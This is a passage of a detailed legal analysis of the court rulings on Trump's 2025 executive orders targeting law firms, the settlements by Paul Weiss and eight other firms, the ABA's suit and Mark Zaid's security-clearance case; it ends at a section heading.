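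Bates thought the order was worse because its targets were lawyers. Judges can rule only on the cases and arguments that lawyers bring them, so a president who scares lawyers away from certain cases also shields his own acts from review. He took this reasoning from *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on the arguments that federally funded lawyers could make. He added that a firm under such an order has a conflict of interest, because what is best for a client may annoy the president. A firm that has made a deal has the same conflict, since it needs to stay in the president's favor.

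The part of his opinion that other companies could use most easily concerns the accusation of discrimination. The First Amendment does not protect discrimination, so Jenner's retaliation claim would fail if the government would have taken the same steps for that reason alone. A real dispute about motive would normally go to a jury, but the government had said it saw no need for a trial. Its evidence of discrimination was Jenner's participation in diversity programs, mainly the Mansfield Rule, and it cited no case holding such programs illegal.

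Bates thought this evidence thin, but for the contracting section he did not need to decide whether Jenner had discriminated. He relied on two Supreme Court cases in which officials had a legitimate aim and still lost:

- In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a state commission sent booksellers letters hinting at prosecution over books it considered obscene. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but the commission had bypassed the trials that would have separated obscene books from lawful ones.
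- In *Vullo*, the National Rifle Association's insurance policies really had broken New York law. The state could pursue those violations, but it could not use them as cover for pushing insurers away from a group whose advocacy it disliked.

So even with proof that Jenner had broken the law, the government would not have been entitled to scare off the firm's clients. It would have had to bring a case against Jenner. Bates also noted that an agency must give notice and a meaningful hearing before it suspends one of its own contractors. He reasoned that the government could hardly owe less to a firm it was cutting off from every contractor at once.

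The government's lawyers argued that nobody could know whether clients would leave. Bates pointed out that Trump had written Section 3 to stop taxpayers' money from reaching Jenner through its clients, and wrote, "On this, the Court agrees with the President."

### Bates on clearances

Bates was the most cautious of the four judges on clearances. He accepted that the suspensions could be described either as decisions to revoke clearances, which *Lee v. Garland* bars courts from reviewing, or as a process for making such decisions, which courts may review. He chose the second description because Trump had invented a procedure for a single firm, in which agencies suspended everyone's clearances first and then considered whose to reinstate. He argued that if courts could not review that procedure, they could not review a blanket suspension of clearances for all Muslims or all Catholics either.

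The comparison is persuasive, but it is hard to separate a decision from a process. Every revocation follows some process, so a lawyer can usually describe a complaint about the result as a complaint about the procedure.

Bates had no doubt that Trump had acted in retaliation but, unlike the other judges, he wrote that this "alone may not be enough" where clearances are concerned. Officials who decide on clearances have to consider what a person says and believes in order to judge their loyalty. He therefore asked whether the government had any real security reason. The government cited Jenner's praise for Weissmann and its decision to rehire him, but Bates found no security concern in either. In a footnote, he admitted to "some brief hesitation" about blocking the clearance section at all. A future order backed by a believable security reason might pass his test, even if anger at a firm's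 speech had also played a part.

Few people at Jenner held clearances, but Bates noted that the suspensions had already begun to affect the firm's ability to represent criminal defendants. At least six employees had clearances for cases at the firm, and three others had or were awaiting them because of military service. Another employee was applying for one to defend someone for free in a federal criminal case.

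His final ruling was also narrow. He held only that Trump had violated the First Amendment. He wrote that the order also threatened Fifth and Sixth Amendment rights, but he did not decide those claims or the rest of the 13 in Jenner's complaint.

He also declined to bar agencies from relying on the accusations in Section 1. His temporary order in March had stopped them from using those accusations to punish Jenner. By May he had concluded that, once the penalties were gone, Section 1 only expressed the government's opinion of the firm, and that Jenner could not sue over possible future uses of it. If an agency later cites the accusations against Jenner, the firm will have to go back to court.

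### Why Leon ruled differently in March and May

WilmerHale was the only one of the four firms to ask for emergency relief on clearances. The Stanford Law Review symposium *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* notes that the temporary orders for the other three did not block the clearance sections. Jenner had not asked Bates to block its clearance section, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer who once said BigLaw is too woke*.

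Judge Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on March 28, the day WilmerHale sued and one day after Trump signed the order. He temporarily blocked the contract and personnel sections but refused to block the clearance suspensions, citing *Lee* for the rule that clearance decisions belong to the executive branch. He added that WilmerHale had not pointed to "persuasive authority" for such an extraordinary step so early in the case.

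On May 27 Leon struck down the clearance section with the rest of the order. He cited no new appeals court decision to explain the change. *Lee* was still binding precedent, and the D.C. Circuit case he now relied on, *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg*, dated from 1993. In *Greenberg*, the court had allowed a constitutional challenge to questions about drug use and mental health that the government asked people seeking clearances. It distinguished how officials gather information from what they then decide about a particular person. Leon applied similar reasoning to WilmerHale's claim. The firm objected that nobody had reviewed its employees individually and that Trump had acted to punish speech, and neither objection depended on what officials later decided about any one lawyer.

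Leon also had more evidence, including a report by J. William Leonard, the firms' expert on clearances, that the blanket suspension of clearances at a firm this size had no precedent. The nearest comparison Leonard could find was the Red Scare, when the government took clearances from people it suspected of Communist sympathies. Leon treated this history as a reason for review, because the court in *Lee* had said that past practice helps define the extent of executive power.

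Leon also relied, as Howell had, on the phrase "national interest" in the clearance section. He counted 27 uses of "national security" in *Lee* and none of "national interest". This reason was weaker, because Trump invoked national security in Section 5 of the same order, and a count of phrases in an earlier judgment is little evidence of why he suspended anyone's clearance.

Leon probably changed course because he had two months to consider the question and was applying a different test. In March, he had to predict from papers filed that day whether the firm would win. He refused to block the suspensions then because WilmerHale had not yet made its case, and he never held that they were lawful. Howell had ruled in the meantime that courts could review them, though Leon did not cite her on this point.

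The delay left WilmerHale's lawyers without court protection for their clearances for 61 days after the order. A company that depends on classified work might not survive a gap that long.

### The rest of Leon's ruling

The government wanted the judges to review the orders section by section, and defended each section as ordinary discretion over buildings, hiring, contracts or clearances. Leon refused. He compared the WilmerHale order to a gumbo, with Section 1 as the roux that held it together. He also noted that Trump had withdrawn the whole Paul Weiss order when that firm made its deal, which he took as evidence that Trump meant the sections to stand or fall together.

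Bates had reached the opposite conclusion four days earlier, citing the same Supreme Court case on executive orders. He thought each section could operate without the others and that Trump would probably have wanted to keep as many as he could.

Leon also decided the claim Howell had left open, that Trump had taken over the work of the courts. Judges have an inherent power to discipline the lawyers who appear before them. If Trump thought WilmerHale had abused the legal process, Leon wrote, he should have asked a judge to sanction the firm. Leon found it particularly troubling that Trump and the executive branch had been on the other side in some of the cases concerned. A company in another business would struggle to use this argument, because courts have no comparable power to discipline a software developer for its products.

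WilmerHale won eight of its 11 claims. Leon dismissed the other three:

- **Equal protection.** The firm had to show that the government treated it differently from similar firms. It never clearly identified those firms, and when Leon asked, its lawyer said there were "so many different ways to come at that". Leon also doubted that Trump had singled out WilmerHale when he had issued or threatened orders against several others.
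- **The right to counsel in civil cases.** Under the Fifth Amendment, Leon required proof that clients could not find other qualified lawyers, and plenty of other firms were available. The Sixth Amendment claim succeeded because a criminal defendant has a right to the particular lawyer he chooses.
- **Conditions on federal spending.** The firm relied on the Spending Clause, which concerns conditions set by Congress. Trump had acted alone.

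Under the equal protection reasoning, the more firms a president punishes, the harder it is for any one of them to show that he singled it out. Howell avoided this problem by comparing Perkins Coie with the many firms that had received no order.

A month after the ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia replaced Leon's formal order with an amended one based on the same opinion.

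### AliKhan's ruling for Susman Godfrey

AliKhan's June 27 ruling is especially thorough on whether Trump's stated reasons for the order concerned anything besides protected speech. The supposed race-based program was the Susman Godfrey Prize, a cash award with no job offer, so the law against employment discrimination did not cover it. At the hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that the prize was not unlawful discrimination. He also conceded that a goal of equal pay for the same work would be unobjectionable without an unlawful quota. The accusation about weakening the military rested on one donation to GLAD, a legal advocacy group that had sued over a Defense Department policy.

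The government also cited that donation as its security reason for suspending everyone's clearance. AliKhan found no evidence that the donation had endangered the military. She noted that the government's own lawyers had described clearance decisions as judgments about a person's loyalty, character and discretion, yet Trump had suspended the clearances of everyone at the firm together, including a lawyer whose clearance came from his military service. She concluded that retaliation was "the only plausible motivation". AliKhan treated the lack of a security justification as part of the proof of retaliation, whereas Bates had looked for one even after finding retaliation.

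The government argued that *Vullo* applies only to officials who use regulatory powers, and that here it was only choosing whom to do business with. AliKhan answered that the Supreme Court had drawn no such distinction. Like Howell, she held that the *Umbehr* balancing test did not apply and that the government would have failed it anyway.

Susman won nine of its ten claims: retaliation, viewpoint discrimination, petitioning, association, due process, fair notice, the right to counsel, equal protection and the separation of powers. AliKhan did not decide the tenth, about conditions on government contracts, because the firm had not argued it when it asked for summary judgment. She accepted the equal protection and Fifth Amendment right-to-counsel claims, both of which Leon had rejected a month before.

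### Were the courts unanimous?

| | Perkins Coie (Howell) | Jenner (Bates) | WilmerHale (Leon) | Susman Godfrey (AliKhan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing president | Obama | George W. Bush | George W. Bush | Biden |
| Days from order to first relief | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Days from order to final judgment | 57 | 59 | 61 | 79 |
| Constitutional violations found | First, Fifth and Sixth Amendments | First Amendment only | First, Fifth and Sixth Amendments; separation of powers | First and Fifth Amendments; separation of powers |
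| Clearance section | Reviewable as a general policy; struck down | Reviewable as a process; struck down for lack of a security reason | Early relief refused; later reviewable as a process and struck down | Reviewable because the harm did not depend on any individual decision; struck down |
| Scope of the injunction | Sections 1 to 5 | Sections 2 to 5; future use of Section 1 left open | Whole order | Whole order |

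All four judges held that Trump had retaliated against protected speech and discriminated by viewpoint, which was enough to decide every case. They also held that courts could review the blanket clearance suspensions and that the firms could challenge the orders before agencies carried them out. Republican presidents appointed two of the judges and Democratic presidents the other two, so party doesn't explain their agreement.

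Beyond that, the judges often agreed that the firm should win but not on the grounds. Howell and AliKhan found a denial of equal protection on facts much like those Leon thought insufficient. Leon and AliKhan accepted the separation of powers claim, which Howell and Bates did not reach. Some of these differences arose because the firms pleaded their cases differently. Susman, for example, made no Sixth Amendment claim, so its absence from AliKhan's list does not mean she disagreed with Howell or Leon.

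The four rulings were not independent tests of the law. The judges sat in the same courthouse, under the same appeals court, and heard much the same defense of nearly identical orders. Bates cited Howell's ruling to support his own on clearances, and AliKhan had all three earlier decisions available to her. All four judges could also rely on Trump's written reasons for the orders. If a president gave no reasons, or only security reasons, a judge would have much less to rely on.

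The judges agreed least about clearances. They reached the same answer for somewhat different reasons, Bates hesitated, and Leon had earlier refused the only request for emergency relief on clearances. The government has appealed all four rulings, and the appeals court could accept everything the judges said about retaliation and still hold that *Lee* bars courts from reviewing the clearance suspensions. If it also agreed with Bates that the sections are separate, the firms would keep their clients and their access to federal buildings, but their lawyers could lose their clearances.

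## Paul Weiss and eight other firms: the settlements

Paul Weiss was the second firm to face an executive order of this kind. Trump signed the order on March 14, 2025, announced a deal with the firm on March 20 and withdrew the order the next day. The New York firm had more than 1,000 lawyers and annual revenue above $2.6 billion, according to The Texas Lawbook. Its revenue was about twice that of Perkins Coie. Eight more firms had made deals by April 11, although Trump had not issued an order against any of them.

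### The order

Trump gave three reasons for the order (Federal Register, 2025). The first was a 2021 lawsuit against people accused of taking part in the January 6 attack on the Capitol. A Paul Weiss partner who had once worked for Robert Mueller brought the suit pro bono for the attorney general of the District of Columbia. The second was Mark Pomerantz, who had left the firm to help Manhattan prosecutors investigate Trump and had later returned. The third was discrimination by race and sex, which Trump said the firm practiced "along with nearly every other large, influential, or industry leading law firm". This third reason cannot explain why he chose Paul Weiss, since he accused nearly every large firm of the same thing.

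The penalties closely followed those in the Perkins Coie order, except that Trump also suspended any clearance Pomerantz held. Two days earlier, Judge Howell had temporarily blocked the contract and personnel sections of the Perkins Coie order. Paul Weiss could therefore cite a recent ruling against the kinds of provisions that threatened its clients, but that ruling did not cover clearances.

### Why the firm made a deal

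Brad Karp, who chaired the firm, explained the decision in an email to staff on March 23. He wrote that the order "could easily have destroyed our firm" and called the situation an "existential crisis", according to ABA Journal's *Paul Weiss leader cites potential 'existential crisis'*. The Global Legal Post's *‘It could have destroyed our firm’* reports that the firm had been preparing to challenge the order in court. Karp told staff that winning would not have been enough, because clients would still think the administration disliked the firm, and some had already said they could not stay.

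Karp also blamed other law firms. He said Paul Weiss had tried to get them to support Covington and Perkins Coie publicly, and had then waited for them to support Paul Weiss. Instead, he wrote, some had been "aggressively soliciting our clients and recruiting our attorneys". Above the Law (2025), which quotes the passage, found his blaming of other firms the most infuriating part of the email.

Karp was defending an unpopular decision, so he had reason to overstate the danger, and he gave no count of clients lost. But his account fits what happened at Perkins Coie and WilmerHale, where clients pulled or paused work despite quick court orders.

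Paul Weiss may have had another motive for settling. Bloomberg Government's *Paul Weiss’ Progressive Culture Fell Victim to the Vampire Rule* reports that some corporate partners had wanted the firm to keep a lower political profile even before Trump returned to office. A firm that earns much of its money from mergers and private equity has less to lose by giving up political cases than a firm that depends on litigation, such as Jenner or Susman Godfrey.

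### Two versions of the terms

Trump set out his version of the deal in the order withdrawing the penalties, the White House's *Addressing Remedial Action by Paul Weiss* (2025). The firm's version differs on several points:

- **Diversity.** Trump wrote that the firm had committed to merit-based hiring "instead of" diversity policies, and in his announcement he said it would not adopt any such policies. The copy of the terms that Karp sent to staff did not mention them.
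- **Choice of clients.** Trump wrote that the firm had adopted "political neutrality" in choosing clients and hiring lawyers. Karp presented this as a promise to take clients whatever their politics, and told staff that the administration would not choose or approve the firm's cases.
- **Pomerantz.** Trump wrote that the firm had acknowledged Pomerantz's "wrongdoing". Pomerantz denied having done anything wrong.
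- **Free work.** Both versions include $40 million of pro bono work, meaning legal work done without charge. Trump listed helping veterans, fairness in the justice system and combating antisemitism among the causes. Karp described these as areas of shared interest and said the work would come on top of the $130 million the firm already did each year.

The dispute over client choice matters most. Neutrality could mean taking on more conservative clients or turning down anyone who wants to sue the president, so each side could tell its own audience what it wanted to hear. The $40 million matters less because, spread over a four-year term, it comes to $10 million a year, less than half a percent of the firm's revenue.

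### What the withdrawal did to the security argument

The Paul Weiss deal became some of the best evidence for the firms that sued. On March 14, Trump suspended the clearances of people at the firm so that officials could review them. On March 21, he revoked the whole order, and in the revocation he listed the firm's promises without mentioning the review or any result. None of the promises, which included free legal work for veterans, concerned classified information or would have reduced any security risk.

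When Trump revoked the entire order, he also lifted the suspension of any clearance Pomerantz held. Pomerantz had promised nothing, and Trump still accused him of wrongdoing in the document revoking the order.

The government could answer that Trump never relied on security alone. He wrote in the March 14 order that those who engage in "blatant discrimination" should not have access to the nation's secrets, so a firm that changed its hiring had addressed his concern. That would explain the withdrawal, but the government would also concede that the suspensions were about the firm's hiring, which the clearance guidelines do not cover.

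Howell and Bates both counted the deal against the government in their rulings.

### Eight more deals

Trump announced the other deals over the following three weeks, mostly in posts on Truth Social. Six of the nine firms were among the 20 that had received letters on March 17 from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination laws.

| Firm | Announced in 2025 | Free work pledged | Pressure beforehand | Other promises |
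|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Weiss | March 20 | $40 million | Executive order | Political neutrality; merit-based hiring |
| Skadden | March 28 | $100 million | EEOC letter; threat of an order | Merit-based hiring; fellowships for causes such as veterans' aid |
| Willkie Farr & Gallagher | April 1 | $100 million | Threat of an order | Merit-based hiring; no refusing clients over politics |
| Milbank | April 2 | $100 million | EEOC letter; threat of an order | As Willkie |
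| Kirkland & Ellis | April 11 | $125 million | EEOC letter; threat of an order | As Willkie; EEOC dropped its inquiry |
| Latham & Watkins | April 11 | $125 million | EEOC letter; threat of an order | As Kirkland |
| Simpson Thacher & Bartlett | April 11 | $125 million | EEOC letter; threat of an order | As Kirkland |
| A&O Shearman | April 11 | $125 million | EEOC letter; threat of an order | As Kirkland |
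| Cadwalader | April 11 | $100 million | Threat of an order | As Willkie |

The nine firms pledged $940 million in free legal work: $40 million from Paul Weiss, $100 million from each of four firms and $125 million from each of the other four. *Big Law sold out to save itself* gives the same total. Elias, who wrote it, is a harsh critic of the deals and the former Perkins Coie partner whose work for Hillary Clinton annoyed Trump. The total is often described as "nearly $1 billion," which is a fair rounding, but it counts pledges, and firms value free work at their own billing rates.

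The size of a settlement tripled in three weeks, even though Paul Weiss was the only one of the nine firms to have received an order. Some of the later firms are much larger, which may explain part of the increase, but Trump had also learned that firms would settle.

Kirkland has since explained how its deal came about in a seven-page letter to three Democratic lawmakers. Raw Story's *'Implicit or overt threats'* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report on the letter. Kirkland wrote that the Paul Weiss deal served as a blueprint. Kirkland hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm, and the lawyer William Burck to help it negotiate. The terms were set out in writing only in Trump's post announcing them. The *Times* also reviewed text messages in which Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, asked a Kirkland partner about the firm's large trade practice, and the partner asked him to call.

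Without a written contract, neither side could easily enforce the deal. Kirkland could say it had promised very little, and Trump could ask for more or issue an order after all.

### Why a firm with a strong case might still settle

Settling was a harder choice in March 2025 than it can look now that all four firms that sued have won, because a law firm can be ruined even while it is winning in court.

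A law firm's main assets are its partners and their clients, and both can leave quickly. Professional ethics rules generally prevent firms from binding lawyers with noncompete agreements, so a partner can join a rival and invite clients to follow. As in a bank run, a partner who expects others to leave has reason to leave first, before the firm's profits and reputation fall. Even a threat that most people at the firm think is illegal can start these departures.

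Clients can leave just as easily even when they expect the firm to win, because a court order protecting the firm from the agencies cannot make clients comfortable sending that firm to negotiate with those agencies.

The comparison below uses invented probabilities and percentages to show how these pressures can outweigh a strong case. It measures lost revenue for a firm that, like Paul Weiss, brings in $2.6 billion a year.

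| Choice and outcome | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue: early court order, most clients stay | 70% | 3% of a year's revenue, or $78 million | $54.6 million |
| Sue: early court order, but clients leave anyway | 25% | 20%, or $520 million | $130 million |
| Sue: no early court order | 5% | 40%, or $1.04 billion | $52 million |
| **Total if the firm sues** | | | **$236.6 million** |
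| Settle: free work | 100% | $40 million | $40 million |
| Settle: partners and clients leave in protest | 100% | 5%, or $130 million | $130 million |
| **Total if the firm settles** | | | **$170 million** |

This firm has a 95 percent chance of winning early relief but still expects to lose about $67 million more by suing than by settling. More than half of the expected cost of suing comes from the second row, where the firm wins in court but loses its clients anyway, as Karp argued could happen.

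The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

- **Clients' nerves.** If the chance that clients leave despite a court order falls from 25 percent to below about 10 percent, and the first outcome becomes that much more likely, suing is cheaper.
- **Backlash.** If settling costs the firm more than about 7.6 percent of a year's revenue in departures, suing is cheaper.
- **Repeat demands.** If there is more than a 28 percent chance that the president will come back with a second order, and the firm would then have to sue at the same expected cost, settling loses its advantage.

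The last assumption seems the weakest part of the case for settling. Trump had just shown that he would penalize a firm for work it had done years earlier, and the deals did not stop him from doing it again.

Whether suing or settling costs a firm less also depends on what other firms do. When one firm sues and wins, the next firm's clients have less reason to panic, so every firm would prefer that another go first. When one settles, it gives nervous clients a safe place to move their work and shows the president that the threat is effective. If the largest firms had all promised not to take each other's clients, suing might have been the cheaper choice for all of them. Karp was complaining about this problem when he criticized his rivals, though Paul Weiss made it worse for the firms that came next by settling.

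The other eight deals are harder to explain by the same arithmetic. A firm with no order yet would lose nothing by refusing unless an order came. On the figures above, even at Paul Weiss's lower price, settling would make sense only if the firm put the chance of an order above 72 percent. Either these firms were nearly certain they were next, or they expected the deals to cost much less than the announced sums. Kirkland's record suggests the second explanation is at least partly right.

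A technology company deciding whether to settle would need to use different numbers. Its engineers may be less able than lawyers to take customers with them, but losing a clearance can end its government work. Anthropic faced a similar choice in 2026.

### What the government got

Kirkland is the only one of the nine firms to have given Congress detailed figures. It reported about 6,491 hours of free work for the government, worth $11.8 million, according to The Dispute Index's *Kirkland & Ellis free legal work for the Trump administration* (2026). That is roughly $1,820 an hour, and about as many hours as three full-time lawyers would bill in a year.

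The Commerce Department received about $4 million of this work and the Defense Department $2.2 million, according to ABA Journal's *Kirkland provided $11.8M in free legal work for Trump administration* (2026). The firm did the rest for a federal agency that finances development, for the Postal Service and for an investment vehicle connected with the Japanese trade deal. Elias, citing the news outlet MSNOW, adds that Kirkland estimated another $18.7 million of free work for outside clients in the causes Trump had listed. If both amounts count toward the pledge, the firm has delivered $30.5 million of its $125 million, or about a quarter, in 19 months.

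Much of the government work had little to do with the causes Trump mentioned when he announced the Paul Weiss deal, such as helping veterans and victims of antisemitism. Those groups are typical pro bono clients, whereas the Commerce Department has its own lawyers and a budget to hire more.

Kirkland turned down several of the administration's requests, and no order against the firm followed. It declined work on the census, on renaming the Kennedy Center and on a Postal Service plan for mail ballots, and it refused to represent a veterans' group that supported Trump's plan for a triumphal arch in Washington. Scripps News' *Trump unsuccessfully pressured law firms to work for free* (2026) reports that the attempt to get free help defending Trump's building projects failed.

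Those refusals are the best evidence for Kirkland's defense, which is that it kept the freedom to choose its work, made no improper exchange and would have considered the same clients without any agreement. The lawmakers call the deal a "corrupt bargain", and one of them, Senator Richard Blumenthal, told the *Times* that the administration's tactics "smacked of implicit or overt threats". The two accounts are partly compatible, because the firm could have made the deal under pressure and still been free to refuse work afterward. If Kirkland would have done the work anyway, the administration gained mainly by having the public see one of the country's largest law firms give in in April 2025.

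It is also unclear whether agencies may accept the work. The Antideficiency Act, which is meant to keep agencies within the budgets Congress sets, bars officials from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies or where another law allows it. Zachary Price, a law professor, told the *Times* that the act has exceptions but that the arrangement violated its spirit. Kirkland answered that the act binds officials, not private firms, and that it does not cover services both sides agree in advance will be free. The first point is a good defense for Kirkland but does not protect the agencies. The second is close to how GAO, Congress's audit office, has long read the act, though GAO looks for a written agreement that the provider will not ask for payment later. The lack of written terms for the overall deal would matter less if Kirkland signed such an agreement for each job.

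### The fight over disclosure

The other settling firms have told Congress much less. In August 2026, Skadden answered a third round of questions with a letter from its outside lawyer, who wrote that the firm's decisions about clients met the highest ethical standards, according to Raw Story's *Law firms that caved to Trump about to 'face plant'* (2026). Law360's *Dems Slam Skadden's 'Nothing To See Here' Trump Deal Reply* reports the lawmakers' complaint that the letter was three sentences long and amounted to "nothing to see here".

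Skadden also represented the chipmaker Intel in the deal that gave the federal government a 10 percent stake in the company. The lawmakers asked whose interests the firm put first. They have not shown that Skadden served Intel badly, and large firms often negotiate with officials they want to stay on good terms with. But a client in Intel's position has reason to ask what its lawyers have promised the government, and that is hard to answer when the firm's agreement with the government is unwritten.

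On November 19, 2026, House Judiciary Committee Democrats pressed the remaining firms for records of any requests for free or discounted work. In their press release, *After One Law Firm Reveals Being Coerced into Providing $11.8 Million* (2026), they counted nine other firms, one more than the publicly announced deals would suggest.

Members of the minority party cannot force firms to answer. Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, has said the settling firms can expect subpoenas from the committee in 2027, according to Political Wire's *Subpoenas Coming for Law Firms Who Capitulated to Trump* (2026). The firms may therefore be investigated by one branch of government because of the deals they made to satisfy another, a risk few of them can have considered in April 2025.

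### Partners, clients and cases not taken

After the deal, seven partners left Paul Weiss for Dunn Isaacson Rhee, a new litigation firm in Washington, according to Thomson's *Stop Karping Says Brad*. One of the new firm's founders, Jeannie Rhee, was the former Mueller prosecutor who had brought the January 6 lawsuit. Thomson attributes the departures to the deal, while Karp told the firm's litigation partners that "disinformation" was spreading about Paul Weiss. Litigators also start their own firms for ordinary reasons, so the deal may not have caused all seven departures.

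Karp gave up the chair in February 2026 for a reason other than the settlement. Fortune (2026) reports that he stepped down after the release of emails involving the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and stayed at the firm to work for clients.

Some business moved toward the firms that fought the orders. In April 2025 Microsoft replaced Simpson Thacher with Jenner in a Delaware lawsuit over its purchase of the video game company Activision Blizzard. The switch attracted attention because Simpson had just settled and Jenner was suing, but a single change of lawyers is weak evidence of a wider shift in the market. The losses at Perkins Coie and WilmerHale are better documented, because partners described them in sworn statements and the government had a chance to dispute them.

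The larger worry is about people who can no longer find a lawyer. Political Wire's *Law Firms That Capitulated to Trump Are On the Sidelines* (2026) quotes a *Times* article about Norm Eisen, a lawyer who has organized many legal challenges to Trump. Over the past decade, Karp was among the first people Eisen called, and Karp gave him free advice without hesitation. The article describes the settling firms as absent from lawsuits over Trump's voting policies. Elias goes further, writing that "Big Law was nowhere to be found" when the administration attacked voting and elections.

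These accounts are believable, but they come from people on one side of the dispute and don't measure how much changed. A good test would count how often each large firm represented opponents of federal policy before and after March 2025, and compare the settling firms with similar firms that neither settled nor received an order. It would also have to include cases that firms turned down, which don't appear in court records. A simple count would not show whether a firm avoided these cases because of its deal, because it feared an order, or because its corporate clients preferred lawyers who keep a low profile.

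The courts required less proof than that, and Howell accepted the settlements as evidence of deterrence. Nine of the richest law firms in the world had settled to avoid the penalties.

### The American Bar Association's suit

The four injunctions protect only the firms that won them. The American Bar Association (ABA), the country's largest lawyers' organization, sought broader protection in June 2025 by suing in federal district court in Washington, D.C., represented by Susman Godfrey. It alleged that the orders, threats and deals formed a single policy of intimidating law firms, and that its members were turning away clients and causes as a result.

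This theory fits the evidence on how the deals spread. Eight firms settled without an order, so a court that looks only at the orders will miss most of what happened. A ruling against the policy as a whole could also protect small firms and individual lawyers, who can't afford to fight the government and whom Trump might never name in an order.

The ABA had a harder case to make than the four firms. Each firm could show the judge a signed order that named it, while the ABA had to prove that an unwritten policy existed and threatened particular members. Federal courts are wary of plaintiffs who have changed their behavior out of fear of what the government might do, and the Supreme Court rejected such a claim in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a challenge to surveillance. The ABA could answer that its members' fear was more concrete, since Trump had already punished several firms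 and announced deals with nine others. An injunction would also be much harder to write, because it would have to stop a president from hinting at future orders rather than tell agencies to ignore an existing one.

### The argument over Karp's choice

Criticism of Paul Weiss began at once, and ABA Journal counted 141 of the firm's former lawyers among the critics. Techdirt's *Paul Weiss’s Shameful Surrender Makes Every Lawyer There Complicit* (2025) pointed out that Perkins Coie had won a court order against nearly identical penalties days earlier. Wehle (2026), in *Big Law’s Billion-Dollar Capitulation*, argues that the damage to the profession and the rule of law will take years to understand.

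Every firm that went to court won, which supports the critics' view of the law. The rulings don't settle Karp's claim about clients, because nobody can know how many would have left Paul Weiss if it had fought the order for the two months Perkins Coie needed to get a final judgment. Paul Weiss may well have avoided a serious loss by settling. But its settlement also harmed the firms that Trump targeted next, starting with Jenner four days after he withdrew the Paul Weiss order.

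## Mark Zaid and the joint appeal: can courts review a revoked clearance?

Mark Zaid lost his security clearance in March 2025, the month Trump began issuing the law firm orders, but Trump named him personally rather than a firm. Zaid is a Washington lawyer who represents intelligence officers, soldiers and other federal employees, including whistleblowers. He won an injunction in December 2025, and the D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeals of that injunction and of the four law firm rulings on the same day. Both appeals depend partly on whether a court may review a clearance decision at all, which is a separate question from whether the decision was lawful.

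### A lawyer on a list

Zaid had held a clearance for more than twenty years, according to Judge Amir Ali's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). In 2019 Zaid advised an intelligence official whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump showed Zaid's photo at a rally, called him a "sleazeball" and later said he should be sued, "maybe for treason". In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the January 6 attack and feared reprisals. Four days later, a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke Zaid's clearance.

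The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the revocation on social media in March. On March 22, Trump signed a memorandum listing people whose access to classified information was "no longer in the national interest" and told every agency head to revoke their clearances. He named 14 people besides Zaid, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025). They included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and the memorandum also covered the rest of Biden's family, as the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) notes.

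Unlike most of the politicians on that list, Zaid needs a clearance to earn a living. After three agencies wrote to say they had revoked his access, he could no longer read a whistleblower complaint he had helped a client file. He also had to disregard classified information he had already learned while representing clients, and he turned new clients away.

Trump had suspended the law firms' clearances pending a review, but he revoked Zaid's outright. The government therefore could not argue, as it had against the firms, that Zaid had sued before anyone made a final decision.

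### Ali's injunction

Zaid sued in May 2025. At a hearing in June, Ali pressed the government's lawyer about a president who stripped clearances from lawyers for being Catholic, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. On December 23, he granted a preliminary injunction. He found that Zaid would probably win on three claims:

- **Retaliation.** The government suggested that Trump might have been protecting classified information. Ali did not find this credible, because Trump had given no such reason in the memorandum and no official had assessed Zaid. He concluded that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the only reason for the revocation.
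- **Due process.** Nobody has a property right in a clearance. But the government must offer a fair procedure when it both shuts someone out of their chosen work and damages their reputation, and Ali found that it had done both. Gabbard's office had announced that the people losing their clearances "abused public trust for political purposes", and in an interview she agreed that the revocations had been "fun".
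- **Right to counsel.** One client, whose case concerned an "anomalous health incident", the official term for the unexplained illness known as Havana syndrome, said there was no other lawyer he trusted who had Zaid's experience in such cases.

The due process claim depended on publicity, because Zaid would have had trouble proving damage to his reputation if the agencies had revoked his clearance quietly. His right-to-counsel claim was stronger than WilmerHale's. Judge Leon had partly rejected WilmerHale's claim because the firm's clients could find other good lawyers, but few lawyers have both a clearance and a practice like Zaid's.

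Ali let three other claims go forward. In the two constitutional claims, Zaid argued that "national interest" was too vague a standard and that Trump had in effect issued a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person without a trial. In the third, he argued that the agencies had broken their own rules, which require written reasons and a chance to reply. The government answered that Trump's memorandum overrode those rules, but Ali pointed out that Trump had told agencies to act "consistent with existing law", which included the rules. A president could avoid this problem by stating in the next memorandum that the usual procedures do not apply.

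The injunction covers only Zaid, and only revocations and denials of access made under the March memorandum. Zaid had asked Ali to order the government to "immediately and fully restore" his clearance. Ali instead barred officials from enforcing the memorandum against Zaid, but left them free to suspend or revoke his clearance for independent reasons through the ordinary process. The injunction took effect on January 13, 2026, nearly ten months after Trump signed the memorandum.

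The government appealed on January 6. The next day it told Ali that it would obey the injunction but left open the possibility of agencies trying to revoke the clearance again for new reasons, as Law360 reports. If they did, Zaid would probably have to show that the new reasons were a cover for the old one. He might not get the chance, because the D.C. Circuit has already held that courts may not review individual clearance decisions made through the usual process.

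### What the court decided in *Lee v. Garland*

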